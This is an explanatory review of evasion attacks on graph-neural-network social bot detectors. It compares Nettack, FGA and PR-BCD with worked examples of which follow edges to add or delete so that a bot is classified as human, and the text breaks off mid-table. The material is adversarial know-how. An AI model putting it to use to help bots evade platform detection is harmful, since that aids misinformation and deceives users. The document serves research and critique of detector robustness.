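# Evasion attacks on graph neural network social bot detectors by rewiring follower edges: Nettack, FGA, PR-BCD and GOttack compared

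## How a graph-based bot detector classifies an account, and what an evasion attack changes

A social bot is a software-operated social network account that passes for a person. Some operators use bots to spread misinformation or meddle in elections, and others sell them as followers. Many bot detectors are graph neural networks (GNNs), models that classify an account using its own profile and posts together with those of the accounts connected to it. These connections are useful because a single bot can copy a plausible profile fairly easily, while a group of bots working for one operator tends to leave a pattern in who follows whom. *BotRGCN* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2021) introduced one of the standard detectors based on this idea.

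If a detector labels an account a bot partly because of its followers and the accounts it follows, the operator may be able to change the label by changing a few of those links, without altering the profile or posts. Four published algorithms choose such changes automatically: Nettack and the Fast Gradient Attack (FGA), both from 2018, PR-BCD (Projected Randomized Block Coordinate Descent, 2021) and GOttack (2025). All four are general attacks on GNNs, not designed specifically for social networks. The main test of them on bot data is in *BOCLOAK* (Mukherjee, Alom and colleagues, 2026), which uses them as baselines for its own attack, also called BOCLOAK.

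### Message passing on the follow graph

A follow graph has one node per account and one edge per follow. The edges have a direction, since A can follow B without B following A. An account's degree is the number of edges it has. Each account also has a feature vector, which is a list of numbers that encodes its profile and posts, and a label, either bot or human. The detector is given the labels for some accounts and has to predict the rest.

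GNNs combine the features and the edges by message passing. In each round, or layer, every account collects the current vectors of its neighbours, condenses them into one vector and merges the result with its own. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *ROBCTRL*, another study of attacks on bot detectors, write the general form as

$$h_v^{(l)}=\sigma\Big(h_v^{(l-1)}\oplus \mathrm{AGG}^{(l)}\big(h_{u}^{(l-1)} : (v,u)\in E\big)\Big)$$

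Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is the vector of account $v$ after $l$ layers, starting from its features. AGG combines the neighbours' vectors through a mean, sum or weighted sum, $\oplus$ merges the result with the account's own vector, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function. After the last layer, a classifier turns each account's vector into a score for "bot" and a score for "human".

The simplest common version is the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling. With two layers it is

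$$Z=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat A\;\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat A X W^{(0)})\;W^{(1)}\big),\qquad \hat A=\tilde D^{-1/2}(A+I)\tilde D^{-1/2}$$

$X$ holds the features, one row per account. $A$ is the adjacency matrix, with a 1 where two accounts share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. Adding the identity matrix $I$ makes every account its own neighbour. $\tilde D$ is the diagonal matrix of degrees, counting the self-edge. Multiplying by $\hat A$ replaces each account's vector with a weighted combination of its own and its neighbours' vectors. The edge between $i$ and $j$ has weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_i \tilde d_j}$. Training sets the matrices $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$, ReLU turns negative values into zero, and softmax converts the final scores into probabilities.

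$\hat A$ appears twice, so an account's score depends on everything within two steps of it. The weights depend on degree, so adding an edge to an account gives it a new neighbour and reduces the weight of every existing one.

### A seven-account example

This example uses a graph small enough to compute by hand, with three bots, T, B1 and B2, and four humans, H1 to H4. The attacker wants the detector to label T, the target, as human. The edges are T–B1, T–H1, B1–B2, H1–H2, H1–H4 and H2–H3. Each bot starts with the feature +1 and each human with −1. In each layer, an account's new value is the unweighted average of its own value and its neighbours' values. After two layers, the detector labels an account a bot if its score is positive.

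| Account | Neighbours | Feature | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | B1, H1 | +1 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| B1 | T, B2 | +1 | 1.000 | 0.778 |
| B2 | B1 | +1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| H1 | T, H2, H4 | −1 | −0.500 | −0.542 |
| H2 | H1, H3 | −1 | −1.000 | −0.833 |
| H3 | H2 | −1 | −1.000 | −1.000 |
| H4 | H1 | −1 | −1.000 | −0.750 |

The first layer gives T a value of (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 0.333. The second layer averages that value with the first-layer values of B1 and H1, giving (0.333 + 1 − 0.5)/3 = 0.278. The toy detector classifies all seven accounts correctly, but T only narrowly, because one of its two neighbours is human.

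The example leaves out edge directions, learned weights and the ReLU step, and it replaces a GCN's square-root weights with a plain average. Its features are also unrealistically good, because real profiles don't include a value like +1 that gives away the account's class. The example still shows that an account's score moves toward the scores of the accounts it is linked to, which is what an edge attack exploits.

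### BotRGCN, GAT and S-HGN

The detectors in the main comparison differ in what they do with the direction of a follow. BotRGCN treats "following" and "follower" as two separate types of edge, on the grounds that following someone and having them follow you are different signals. Feng and colleagues give its layer as

$$x_i^{(l+1)}=\Theta_{\text{self}}\,x_i^{(l)}+\sum_{r}\sum_{j\in N_r(i)}\frac{1}{|N_r(i)|}\,\Theta_r\,x_j^{(l)}$$

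where $r$ runs over the two edge types and $N_r(i)$ is the set of neighbours of account $i$ under type $r$. So the layer averages the accounts that $i$ follows and passes them through one learned matrix, and it averages the followers of $i$ and passes them through another. A bot that follows a hundred humans and a bot with a hundred human followers come out differently, which is impossible in a model that ignores direction. The account's own vector also has a matrix to itself and stays out of both averages. In the seven-account example T's own +1 counts for less with every neighbour it gains, and in BotRGCN that dilution doesn't happen.

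The input to the first layer joins four sets of features:

- the profile description, which the language model RoBERTa turns into a vector
- the account's tweets, which go through RoBERTa in the same way and then into an average
- six numbers: followers, followings, likes, statuses, active days and the length of the screen name
- eleven yes-or-no properties of the profile, for instance whether the account is verified and whether it still has the default picture.

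An edge attack changes none of this. In Feng and colleagues' experiments with reduced inputs, every set of features contributed to accuracy, and the yes-or-no properties contributed most. The edges also matter, since the detector did worse when its relational layers were replaced with a plain GCN or with a network that ignores the graph. But the training graph had 229,580 accounts and only 227,979 edges, about one per account, and in a graph that sparse much of the evidence has to come from the profile and the text.

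Two of the six numbers are counts of follow edges. On a live platform, a new follow would raise the matching count by one, but Mukherjee and colleagues assume that feature vectors stay fixed. This probably matters little when an attack changes only a few edges, because one extra follow barely changes a count that the detector has standardised across all accounts.

GAT, the graph attention network, replaces the fixed weights of a GCN with learned ones. It computes a weight for each edge from the vectors of the two accounts, so some neighbours influence the result more than others. It doesn't distinguish types of edge. Mukherjee and colleagues describe GAT as a model for "heterogeneous graphs" (graphs with several types of node or edge), but they list no edge types in its settings, and Qiao, Li and colleagues (2024) classify it as homogeneous in *BotSim*. The attacked version has four layers,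 twice as many as BotRGCN, so accounts up to four steps away can affect a score.

S-HGN, also written Simple-HGNN, computes attention weights as GAT does but includes the edge type in the computation, so a follower and a followed account with identical features can receive different weights. This distinguishes edge types with fewer parameters than BotRGCN's separate matrices require. S-HGN also passes the first layer's attention weights to the second layer.

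There is some evidence that keeping the two directions separate helps. *BOCLOAK* tests a third relational detector, the Relational Graph Transformer (RGT). In RGT's original paper, *Heterogeneity-aware Twitter Bot Detection with Relational Graph Transformers* (2021), the detector performed better on the graph with both follower and following edges than on any reduced version. Researchers still test these detectors, although they are several years old. For example, *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) trains S-HGN, BotRGCN and RGT to see whether they can detect bots that run on language models.

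Mukherjee and colleagues write in *BOCLOAK* that a single human follower can mislead BotRGCN, a leading detector, in 81.50% of cases. They sorted existing TwiBot-22 bots by the kinds of edge they had and counted how many BotRGCN missed, but didn't add followers to any account. Bots that humans follow probably also have more convincing profiles, and BotRGCN misses many bots in that dataset anyway, so the figure is a correlation and doesn't measure the effect of an attack.

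### What an evasion attack changes

An evasion attack changes the graph after training. The attacker alters some edges, and the detector classifies accounts on the altered graph using the parameters it learned from the original. In a poisoning attack, the detector trains on the altered graph. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, measured both by generating one set of edits, testing the existing model on it, and then retraining and testing again. On Cora, a citation network of scientific papers, a single Nettack edit per target fooled a GCN 29.6% of the time without retraining and 33.5% with it. A platform that regularly retrains on fresh data would face something like poisoning. The bot experiments here all test evasion.

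The unit of change is the edge flip, which adds an absent edge or deletes a present one. The budget Δ is the largest number of flips the attacker may make for one target. In symbols, with $A$ the adjacency matrix before the attack and $A'$ the matrix after it,

$$\sum_{u<v}|A_{uv}-A'_{uv}|\le\Delta$$

This is the form for undirected graphs. With directed edges, the sum runs over ordered pairs, so making two accounts follow each other counts as two flips. The full definitions in both papers also count changed feature entries, but that term is zero when an attack changes only edges. Mukherjee and colleagues use budgets of 1, 3 and 5 for attacks on existing bots and allow flips only on edges connected to the target. Their unconstrained setting allows any of these edges to change. Their constrained setting rules out new edges that would make a human follow the target, because a bot's operator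 can't control whom people follow.

To compare flips, an attacker needs a measure of how close the target is to changing sides, and the usual one is the margin. For an account $v$ whose true class is $y$,

$$M_v=g(v)_y-\max_{c\neq y}g(v)_c$$

where $g(v)_c$ is the detector's score for class $c$. With two classes, a bot's margin is its bot score minus its human score. It is positive while the detector is right, and the attack succeeds once it drops below zero. In the seven-account example the score can serve as the bot score with the human score set at zero, which makes T's margin 0.278.

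With a budget of one, T has six possible flips, one for each other account (two deletions and four additions). Adding the edge T–H3 lowers T's first-layer value from 0.333 to 0, because T now averages two bots and two humans. It also raises H3's first-layer value from −1 to −0.333, because H3 now has a bot for a neighbour. T's final score is then (0 + 1 − 0.5 − 0.333)/4 = 0.042. The flip removes 85% of the margin, but the detector still labels T a bot. Had H3 stayed at −1, T would have scored −0.125 and been classified as human. Linking to a human therefore helps a bot somewhat less than the human's original value suggests, because the link also makes the human look more like a bot.

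The success rate is the share of target bots, all correctly classified before the attack, that the detector labels human afterwards, so near misses of this kind don't count. Most of the papers call it the misclassification rate. Mukherjee and colleagues draw 50 correctly classified bots at random and restore the original graph before attacking each one, so the edges changed for one target don't affect the attack on the next.

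### What the attacker knows

An attacker needs a model to compute a margin, and attackers differ in how much of the detector they can inspect. Ngo and colleagues define a white-box attacker as having both the detector's parameters and the labels, a black-box attacker as having neither, and a grey-box attacker as having the training data and labels but no view of the detector. A grey-box attacker can train a surrogate model on the same data and choose the flips that work best against it, in the hope that they also work against the detector.

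Other papers define these terms differently. Yang and colleagues use "black-box" for an operator who knows nothing of the detector's inner workings, and they add that bot operators can't normally see the whole network either. Mukherjee and colleagues also call their attacker black-box, although this attacker has the training graph and its labels and can watch which accounts the platform removes. Ngo and colleagues' definitions would make that attacker grey-box, which is an odd mismatch because the two papers share four authors. Grey-box is the better description, and it assumes the attacker has generous access. Someone running bots on a real platform would have to collect the follow graph account by account, and would learn the platform's labels only from suspensions.

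*BOCLOAK* lists a two-layer GCN with 64 hidden units as the surrogate for Nettack, FGA, PR-BCD and GOttack. A GCN has no edge types, so the four attacks choose which edges to flip using a model that can't tell a follower from a followed account. They then try those flips on BotRGCN and S-HGN, which can. The seven-account example is simplified, but its two-layer average without directions is close to what the surrogate computes.

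### Three datasets, and what their edges record

Mukherjee and colleagues run the attacks on three datasets. They report the sizes and average degrees below, and the shares of bots are calculated from their counts.

| Dataset | Accounts | Edges | Share of bots | Average degree, bots | Average degree, humans | An edge between accounts records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-15 | 5,301 | 14,220 | 63% | 0.22 | 5.18 | a Twitter follow |
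| TwiBot-22 | 1,000,000 | 170,185,937 | 14% | 3.56 | 7.00 | a Twitter follow |
| BotSim-24 | 2,907 | 46,518 | 34% | 19.23 | 59.12 | an interaction on Reddit, mainly replies |

Cresci-15 contains early spam bots, fake followers and genuine users. Its bots are nearly isolated. Their average degree is 0.22, so at least 78% of them have no edges. For those bots, the detector has only the account's own features to use, and adding a first edge is a large change. TwiBot-22 is by far the largest of the three datasets and the hardest for detectors. Mukherjee and colleagues describe its annotations as high-quality, but Qiao and colleagues classify it as weakly labelled, meaning that its labels come from imperfect automatic signals. If Qiao and colleagues are right, some of the "bots" that an attack causes a detector to classify as human may actually be human.

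The reported average degrees don't match the edge counts. For BotSim-24, 46,518 edges over 2,907 accounts give an average degree of 16 if each edge counts once and 32 if it counts at both ends, but the reported overall average is 45.39. For TwiBot-22, the reported average is 6.67, but the edge count would give at least 170. The most likely explanation for TwiBot-22 is that its 170 million edges include relations of every kind, such as those between accounts and tweets, and that the follow graph has only a few million edges. I have no similar explanation for BotSim-24. Bots are probably less connected than humans in every dataset, and BotSim-24 is probably much denser than the others, but the exact values are less reliable.

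Before any attack, BotRGCN reaches an F1 score of 0.98 on Cresci-15, 0.58 on TwiBot-22 and 0.96 on BotSim-24 in *BOCLOAK*, by Mukherjee and colleagues. (F1 combines the share of bots that a detector catches with the share of flagged accounts that are bots, and its maximum is 1.) The first two scores are close to the 0.973 and 0.575 reported in *TwiBot-22* (2022), the paper that introduced that dataset. On BotSim-24, however, the detectors that *BOCLOAK* attacks score well above those that Qiao and colleagues trained when they introduced the dataset: 0.96 against 0.867 for BotRGCN, 0.92 against 0.831 for S-HGN, and 0.95 against 0.731 for GAT. Different features or a different way of averaging F1 might explain the gaps.

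Mukherjee and colleagues define the edges of their social graph as follow relations. This seems right for the two Twitter datasets, though the evidence is indirect. BotRGCN builds its graph from follow relations, and of the nine datasets compared in *TwiBot-22*, the paper reports BotRGCN scores only for Cresci-15, TwiBot-20 and TwiBot-22.

The edges in BotSim-24 are interactions between accounts, not follows. Its 1,907 humans are real Reddit users from six news forums, and its 1,000 bots are simulated accounts that run on the language model GPT-4o-mini and try to insert disinformation into the discussion. For the humans, Qiao and colleagues collected posts, two levels of comments, timestamps and profiles, but no follow lists. The bots can post, comment, repost, like and browse, but not follow. Qiao and colleagues describe interactions between accounts as including first-level and second-level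 replies. The project's code repository, QQQQQQBY's *BotSim*, offers follower networks as an option for other platforms, but BotSim-24 comes from the Reddit version. "Follower" and "following" are therefore at best loose names for the two ends of a reply. The dataset also has three types of edge, while the relational detectors in *BOCLOAK* have settings for two. If those settings apply to the attacked graph, at least one type must have been merged or omitted.

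On BotSim-24, a flip that adds an edge from a bot to a human therefore amounts to writing a reply. Any bot can do this at will, but the reply would also add text to the account, which the detector reads. The humans' comments come from real discussions that took place without the simulated bots, so no human in the data can have answered a bot. Any reply edge between the two groups should therefore start from the bot, and a detector that treats the two edge directions separately would have had no human replies to bots to learn from.

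## Nettack: choosing the edge that most reduces the margin

Nettack tries every allowed edge flip on a simplified copy of the detector, applies the one that lowers the target's margin most, and repeats until the budget runs out. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann introduced it in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (2018), mainly as a poisoning attack. They treat evasion, which the bot experiments test, as a simpler variant.

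### A surrogate without the non-linearity

The surrogate starts from the two-layer GCN. Nettack removes the ReLU step between the layers, which leaves the two multiplications by $\hat A$ side by side and lets the two weight matrices merge into one:

$$Z'=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat A\hat A X W^{(0)}W^{(1)}\big)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat A^2XW\big)$$

Softmax can go too, because the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two raw scores. With the classes bot and human, the surrogate's margin for target $T$ is then a weighted sum:

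$$M_T=\sum_i[\hat A^2]_{Ti}\,c_i,\qquad c_i=x_i\cdot(w_{\text{bot}}-w_{\text{human}})$$

Here $x_i$ is the feature vector of account $i$, and $w_{\text{bot}}$ and $w_{\text{human}}$ are the two columns of $W$. $c_i$ is the surrogate's score for how bot-like the account's own features are. A flip changes only the weights $[\hat A^2]_{Ti}$, not the $c_i$. The seven-account example has this form, with its features of +1 and −1 as the $c_i$ and its weights from plain averaging.

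### The score of a flip and the greedy loop

The score of a candidate flip $e$ is the surrogate's loss on the graph with that flip made:

$$s(e)=\max_{c\neq y}\,[\hat A'^2XW]_{T,c}-[\hat A'^2XW]_{T,y}$$

where $y$ is the target's true class and $\hat A'$ is the normalised adjacency matrix after the flip. This is the margin with its sign reversed, so the highest score belongs to the flip that leaves the lowest margin. Nettack then runs a loop:

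1. List the flips that the constraints allow on the current graph.
2. Compute the score of each one.
3. Make the flip with the highest score, update the graph and start again, until the budget is gone.

The search is greedy. It takes the best single flip at each step without considering later flips, so it can miss two flips that work only in combination. Checking every pair would avoid this, but a target in a graph of 3,000 accounts has about 4.5 million pairs to check.

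Nettack computes each score exactly, while FGA and PR-BCD estimate the effect of a flip from a gradient. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but a flip adds or removes a whole edge. When Zügner and colleagues plotted gradients against the true changes in the loss, the two often differed, sometimes even in sign. Nettack uses gradients only to edit features, although Ngo and colleagues call it gradient-based.

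### What a greedy attacker picks in the seven-account graph

T has six possible flips. The table shows T's final score after each one, first with the example's plain averaging and then with the square-root GCN weights that Nettack's surrogate uses.

| Flip | T's score, plain averaging | T's score, GCN weights |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.278 | 0.310 |
| delete T–B1 | −0.250 | −0.117 |
| add T–H2 | 0.000 | 0.005 |
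| add T–H3 | 0.042 | 0.028 |
| add T–H4 | 0.042 | 0.057 |
| add T–B2 | 0.500 | 0.535 |
| delete T–H1 | 1.000 | 0.924 |

A greedy attacker deletes T–B1, the only flip that takes the score below zero under either set of weights. With plain averaging, T's first-layer value falls to (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and its final score is (0 − 0.5)/2 = −0.25. The deletion removes B1's value of +1 from both layers and leaves H1 with half the weight in T's average. Adding an edge to a human would only reduce B1's weight to a quarter.

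The best addition is T–H2, which puts T exactly on the boundary. H2 is a better choice than H3 because it has two human neighbours instead of one. Adding T as a neighbour raises H2's first-layer value to −0.5, whereas it would raise H3's to −0.333. A simple rule such as "follow any human" would not distinguish between them, but Nettack does because it recomputes the whole score for every candidate.

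With a budget of two, the loop continues after the label has changed. Its second flip adds T–H2 and lowers the score to −0.444. No other pair of flips in this graph lowers the score further, so the greedy search finds an optimal pair.

An attacker can delete T–B1 only if T already has a bot neighbour. In *Topology-Aware Gated Graph Neural Network for Social Bot Detection*, Pi, Xian and colleagues describe direct links between bots as scarce in social graphs. This fits Mukherjee and colleagues' counts for TwiBot-22, where 635 bots followed another bot and 945 had a bot follower, while 6,475 had a human follower. Without the T–B1 deletion, no single flip in the example makes T's score negative, but adding T–H2 and then T–H3 lowers it to −0.107.

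### Scoring thousands of flips cheaply

Recomputing $\hat A^2$ for every candidate would be very slow. Nettack needs only T's row of that matrix, and in a two-layer model that row is zero for every account more than two steps away. For an account $i$ other than T, the entry is

$$[\hat A^2]_{Ti}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_T\tilde d_i}}\left(\frac{a_{Ti}}{\tilde d_T}+\frac{a_{Ti}}{\tilde d_i}+\sum_k\frac{a_{Tk}\,a_{ki}}{\tilde d_k}\right)$$

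where $a_{Ti}$ is 1 if T and $i$ share an edge, and $\tilde d$ is a degree that includes the self-edge. The sum runs over the neighbours that T and $i$ have in common. A flip changes the degrees of only two accounts, so it affects only a few of these terms. Nettack subtracts their old values and adds the new ones, which takes the same short time however large the graph is.

Before any flip, the weight of H1 in T's score is (1/3 + 1/4)/√12 = 0.168. Adding the edge T–H2 raises T's degree, counting the self-edge, from three to four. It also gives T and H1 a shared neighbour, H2, whose degree is now also four. The new weight of H1 is (1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4)/√16 = 0.188.

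For an attack on the target's own edges, computation grows linearly with the budget, the number of accounts and the size of the target's two-step neighbourhood. Zügner and colleagues therefore call the method scalable, but the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) concludes that it can't handle large graphs. Attacking many targets still takes a lot of computation because each one needs its own search. On TwiBot-22, which has a million accounts, attacking 50 targets with five flips each would require about 250 million scores, each involving a whole neighbourhood.

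### The test on the degree distribution

A budget limits how much the attacker changes, but a small change can still be conspicuous. Nettack therefore rejects any flip after which the degrees in the graph no longer look as if they came from the original distribution. It assumes that the degrees follow a power law, in which the share of accounts with degree $x$ is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$. From the $n$ accounts with at least $d_{\min}$ edges, it estimates

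$$\alpha\approx1+n\Big[\sum_i\log\frac{d_i}{d_{\min}-\tfrac12}\Big]^{-1}$$

and computes the log-likelihood

$$l=n\log\alpha+n\alpha\log d_{\min}-(\alpha+1)\sum_i\log d_i$$

It does this for the original graph $G$, for the changed graph $G'$ and for the two sets of degrees pooled together. The test statistic compares two separate power laws with a single shared one:

$$\Lambda=2\,l(G)+2\,l(G')-2\,l(\text{pooled})$$

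Nettack accepts a flip only if $\Lambda<0.004$. This cut-off is unusually strict for a statistical test, since it would reject 95% of pairs of independent samples drawn from the same power law. Zügner and colleagues chose it to avoid passing a manipulated graph, even if that meant many false alarms.

The published formula originally had a plus sign before $(\alpha+1)$. An erratum on the paper's page at the Technical University of Munich corrects it to a minus and dates the fix to December 2021. DeepRobust, a library of graph attacks and defences, still has the plus sign in its version of the test. GreatX, another such library, uses the minus sign in the version that its Nettack implementation calls. With a minimum degree of two, the wrong sign makes $\Lambda$ roughly two to three times as large for a small change, so the faulty test rejects some flips that the correct one would allow.

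### When no admissible flip remains

In the seven-account graph, the degree test rejects all six flips. With the minimum degree of two that GreatX uses, the values of $\Lambda$ range from 0.11 to 0.73, far above the cut-off. Only four accounts have two or more edges, so any flip changes a large part of the distribution. The choice of T–B1 above therefore assumes that the test is turned off.

The 2018 paper doesn't specify what the algorithm should do when no candidates remain. In GreatX, the loop takes the best remaining candidate without checking that there is one, so an empty list would most likely stop the program with an error. Someone who catches the error and keeps the unchanged graph would record a failed attack, even though no flip was ever chosen using the surrogate.

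This should rarely happen on the bot datasets, because $\Lambda$ is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the graph. Suppose 2,000 accounts have at least two edges each, and the average logarithm of their degrees is 1.3. A flip that takes one bot and one human from three edges to four then gives a $\Lambda$ of about 0.00015. Five such flips at the same bot give about 0.003, which still passes. With budgets of one to five, the test probably barely restricts attacks on any of the three datasets.

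It also measures the wrong thing if the aim is to hide from a platform. A bot that suddenly follows five strangers barely changes the whole network's distribution, but a moderator who looks at the account's recent activity could easily notice. The extended journal version, *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020), reports patterns in the edits as a first step toward detecting such attacks.

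GreatX also filters out deletions that would leave an account with no edges. Most bots in Cresci-15 have no edges to delete, so their only possible flips are additions, with or without this filter.

### Attacks through neighbours, and edits to features

The attacks described so far are direct, meaning they change the target's own edges. Nettack also has an influencer attack, which changes edges or features only at other accounts that the attacker controls. An operator might do this with hijacked accounts or with other bots near the target.

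In the example, the attacker could have B1, rather than T, follow humans. Adding B1–H2 lowers B1's first-layer value from 1 to 0.5 and T's final score from 0.278 to 0.111. Adding B1–H3 lowers T's score further to 0.011, and a third edge, B1–H4, makes it negative, at −0.056. The direct attack needed only one flip. The bot experiments exclude influencer attacks because Mukherjee and colleagues allow changes only to the target's own edges.

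Nettack can also edit features if they are binary, such as whether a word appears in a paper's abstract. The surrogate is linear in the features, so the gradient gives the exact effect of a feature change. In each round, Nettack compares the best feature edit with the best edge flip and makes whichever has the higher score.

A second test keeps feature edits plausible by allowing a new word only if it already occurs often enough with the account's other words elsewhere in the data. Without the test, Nettack disguised neural-network papers by adding words such as "david", which almost never occur in that class. Edge flips had a stronger effect on the surrogate than feature edits, and a mix of both needed only about three changes to cause a misclassification on the Cora-ML citation network. Only Nettack's edge flips apply to the bot comparison, because the comparison keeps features fixed and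 BotRGCN's RoBERTa input vectors aren't binary.

### The 2018 experiments

Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack on two citation networks, Cora-ML (2,810 papers) and Citeseer (2,110), and on PolBlogs, a network of 1,222 political blogs. In each of five random splits, they chose 40 targets from the correctly classified nodes: the ten with the highest margins, the ten with the lowest and 20 at random. The budget was the target's degree plus two, enough to delete all of the target's edges and add two new ones. They retrained the model after each attack, so the main results are for poisoning. The table shows the share of targets that a GCN still classified correctly.

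| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| Nettack, direct | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| gradient baseline, direct | 3% | 7% | 41% |
| random edges to other classes | 61% | 60% | 36% |
| Nettack, through five neighbours | 67% | 62% | 86% |

Direct attacks without retraining also made the GCN misclassify almost every target. The edits, still chosen using the linear surrogate, transferred to two other kinds of model. DeepWalk, which learns from the edges alone, classified 1% to 6% of the targets correctly, while Column Networks, another graph model, classified 17% to 47% correctly.

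The paper probably swaps the figures for these two models without an attack. It gives DeepWalk 63% on the clean PolBlogs graph and 91% after the influencer attack, which would mean the attack helped. The conference poster by Zügner and colleagues has the two columns the other way round, with DeepWalk at 92% before the attack.

Nodes with many edges were slightly harder to attack. After a direct attack, the model still classified 0.3% of targets with one to five edges correctly, compared with 5% of those with 100 or more. The attack's budget grew with the target's degree, so the difference should be larger under a fixed budget. Ngo and colleagues add that the usual choice of targets, copied from the Nettack paper, may include too few high-degree nodes and so make the attacks look more effective than they are.

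Their own retest deliberately includes the ten correctly classified nodes with the highest degree and the ten with the lowest. With a single flip per target and no retraining, Nettack fooled a GCN on 28.1% of the CiteSeer targets, close to its result on Cora. The near-total success reported in 2018 therefore doesn't show what one flip can do. Much of the gap probably comes from the difference in budget, although they also tuned the models more carefully and used different splits in the retest.

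Zügner and colleagues also tested how much of the network an attacker has to see. They gave Nettack only the part of Cora nearest to the target, trained the surrogate on that part and applied the edits to the full graph. Direct attacks still did substantial damage when Nettack saw 10% of the graph, while influencer attacks needed about 75%. This partly answers the objection by Yang and colleagues that bot operators can't see the whole network, since an operator might need to see only the accounts around one bot and their labels.

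### Whether the method's premises hold on a follow graph

Nettack can work on an unseen detector only if its surrogate ranks edge flips in roughly the same order as the detector would. The 2018 results support this for a GCN, which differs from the surrogate by little more than the ReLU step. BotRGCN differs more from the surrogate because it leaves an account's own vector out of the neighbour averages.

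A small change to the example shows why that matters. Suppose that, in each layer, an account's new value is half its own value plus half the average of its neighbours. T then starts at 0.333. Adding T–H2, which brought it to zero under plain averaging, now leaves it at 0.111. Deleting T–B1 still succeeds, giving −0.333. The surrogate would rank these two flips correctly but overestimate the effect of the addition, because new neighbours dilute T's own features in the surrogate. An attacker who can only add edges can therefore succeed on the surrogate but fail on the detector.

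The second premise, that edges have no direction, is false for a follow graph. Each Nettack flip changes both of the edge's entries in the adjacency matrix, and the GreatX code does the same. The degree test has the same limitation, and DeepRobust's version assumes undirected graphs, according to its documentation. On Twitter, "add T–H2" could mean that T follows H2, that H2 follows T, or both. Anyone applying Nettack to a follow graph has to choose one of these. Adding both directions uses two flips and includes a follow that the operator can't create, while adding only T's own follow may reduce the margin less than the surrogate predicted.

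How much is lost by ignoring edge direction depends on how the detector uses each direction. In the TwiBot-22 counts from Mukherjee and colleagues, BotRGCN missed 75% of the bots that followed at least one human and 71% of those that at least one human followed. For bots with ties to other bots, the corresponding shares were 54% and 51%. The share missed therefore differed more by the neighbour's class than by the direction of the follow. This is weak support for a method that ignores direction, because the groups overlap and the counts show only correlation.

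The third premise, that all edges have the same type, holds for GAT but not for BotRGCN or S-HGN. Because BotRGCN uses a separate matrix for each edge type, an edge to the same human can change the score by different amounts, or even in opposite directions, depending on who follows whom. Nettack's surrogate scores both follow directions the same, so it can identify humans whose features look very unlike a bot's, but not which direction works better.

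## FGA and PR-BCD: choosing edges by gradient

FGA and PR-BCD replace Nettack's exact scores with a gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes as each edge changes slightly. One gradient covers every possible flip and takes only a few times as much computation as running the surrogate once. FGA uses the gradient to estimate the effect of a whole flip, which introduces error because the gradient describes only small changes. PR-BCD changes the edges gradually to try to reduce this error.

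### Edges with fractional weights

A follow either exists or doesn't, so strictly speaking the loss has no slope with respect to an edge. The GCN formula, however, works for any non-negative numbers in the adjacency matrix. If the edge T–H2 has a weight of 0.1, H2's vector enters T's sum at a tenth of its usual strength, and both degrees rise by 0.1. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, turned this into an attack by writing the changed graph as

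$$A'=A+C\circ S,\qquad C_{ij}=1-2A_{ij}\ \ (i\neq j),\qquad \sum_{i<j}S_{ij}\le\Delta$$

Here $\circ$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. $C_{ij}$ is +1 for an absent edge, which the attacker can add, and −1 for a present one, which the attacker can delete. If $S_{ij}$ can only be 0 or 1, this is the ordinary budget constraint. Xu and colleagues let $S_{ij}$ take any value from 0 to 1, so that $S_{ij}=0.3$ moves the edge 30% of the way to its flipped state. The loss then has a gradient for every possible edge, including absent ones.

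In the seven-account graph with plain averaging, T's score falls from 0.278 to 0.225 when T–H2 has weight 0.1, to 0.082 at weight 0.5 and to 0 at the full weight of 1. The slope is −0.574 at weight 0 and −0.094 at weight 1. Extrapolating from the starting slope would give a drop of 0.574 for the full edge, about twice the actual drop of 0.278.

### FGA: flip the edge with the largest gradient

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding*, introduced FGA. It works as follows:

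1. Train a two-layer GCN on the original graph.
2. Compute the target's cross-entropy loss, $L_T=-\ln p_{\text{true}}$, where $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability that the GCN gives to the target's true class. The loss grows as this probability falls.
3. Compute $g_{ij}=\partial L_T/\partial A_{ij}$ for every pair of accounts. The graph is undirected, so replace $g_{ij}$ and $g_{ji}$ with their average.
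4. Discard the pairs whose sign calls for an impossible flip. A positive gradient means that adding the edge raises the loss, which helps only if the edge is absent. A negative gradient calls for a deletion, which requires an edge to delete.
5. Flip the remaining pair with the largest absolute gradient, recompute the gradient on the changed graph, and repeat until the budget runs out.

The GCN's weights stay fixed throughout. Like Nettack, FGA has a direct and an indirect version, and Chen and colleagues add an unlimited version that can change any edge. The bot experiments use only the direct version.

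In the 2018 experiments, direct FGA was more effective than Nettack against a GCN. With up to 20 flips per target, FGA succeeded on 86% of targets in PolBlogs and 100% in Cora and Citeseer, compared with 83%, 93% and 88%, respectively, for Nettack. FGA also needed fewer flips, averaging 3.2 on Cora against Nettack's 6.1, with each failure counted as 20. Chen and colleagues retrained the GCN on each changed graph, so these results are for poisoning rather than evasion.

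Two differences may explain why FGA's gradient estimates beat Nettack's exact scores. Nettack's scores are exact only for its linear surrogate, while FGA differentiates a GCN with the ReLU step included. Nettack's edge changes also have to pass a degree test, which FGA doesn't have.

### Where the estimate and the true effect disagree

For each of T's six flips, the table compares the first-order estimate with the true change in T's score. The estimate assumes that the starting slope holds over the whole flip. The attacker wants the most negative change.

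| Flip | Estimate, plain averaging | True change | Estimate, GCN weights | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delete T–B1 | −0.315 | −0.528 | −0.279 | −0.427 |
| add T–H2 | −0.574 | −0.278 | −0.585 | −0.305 |
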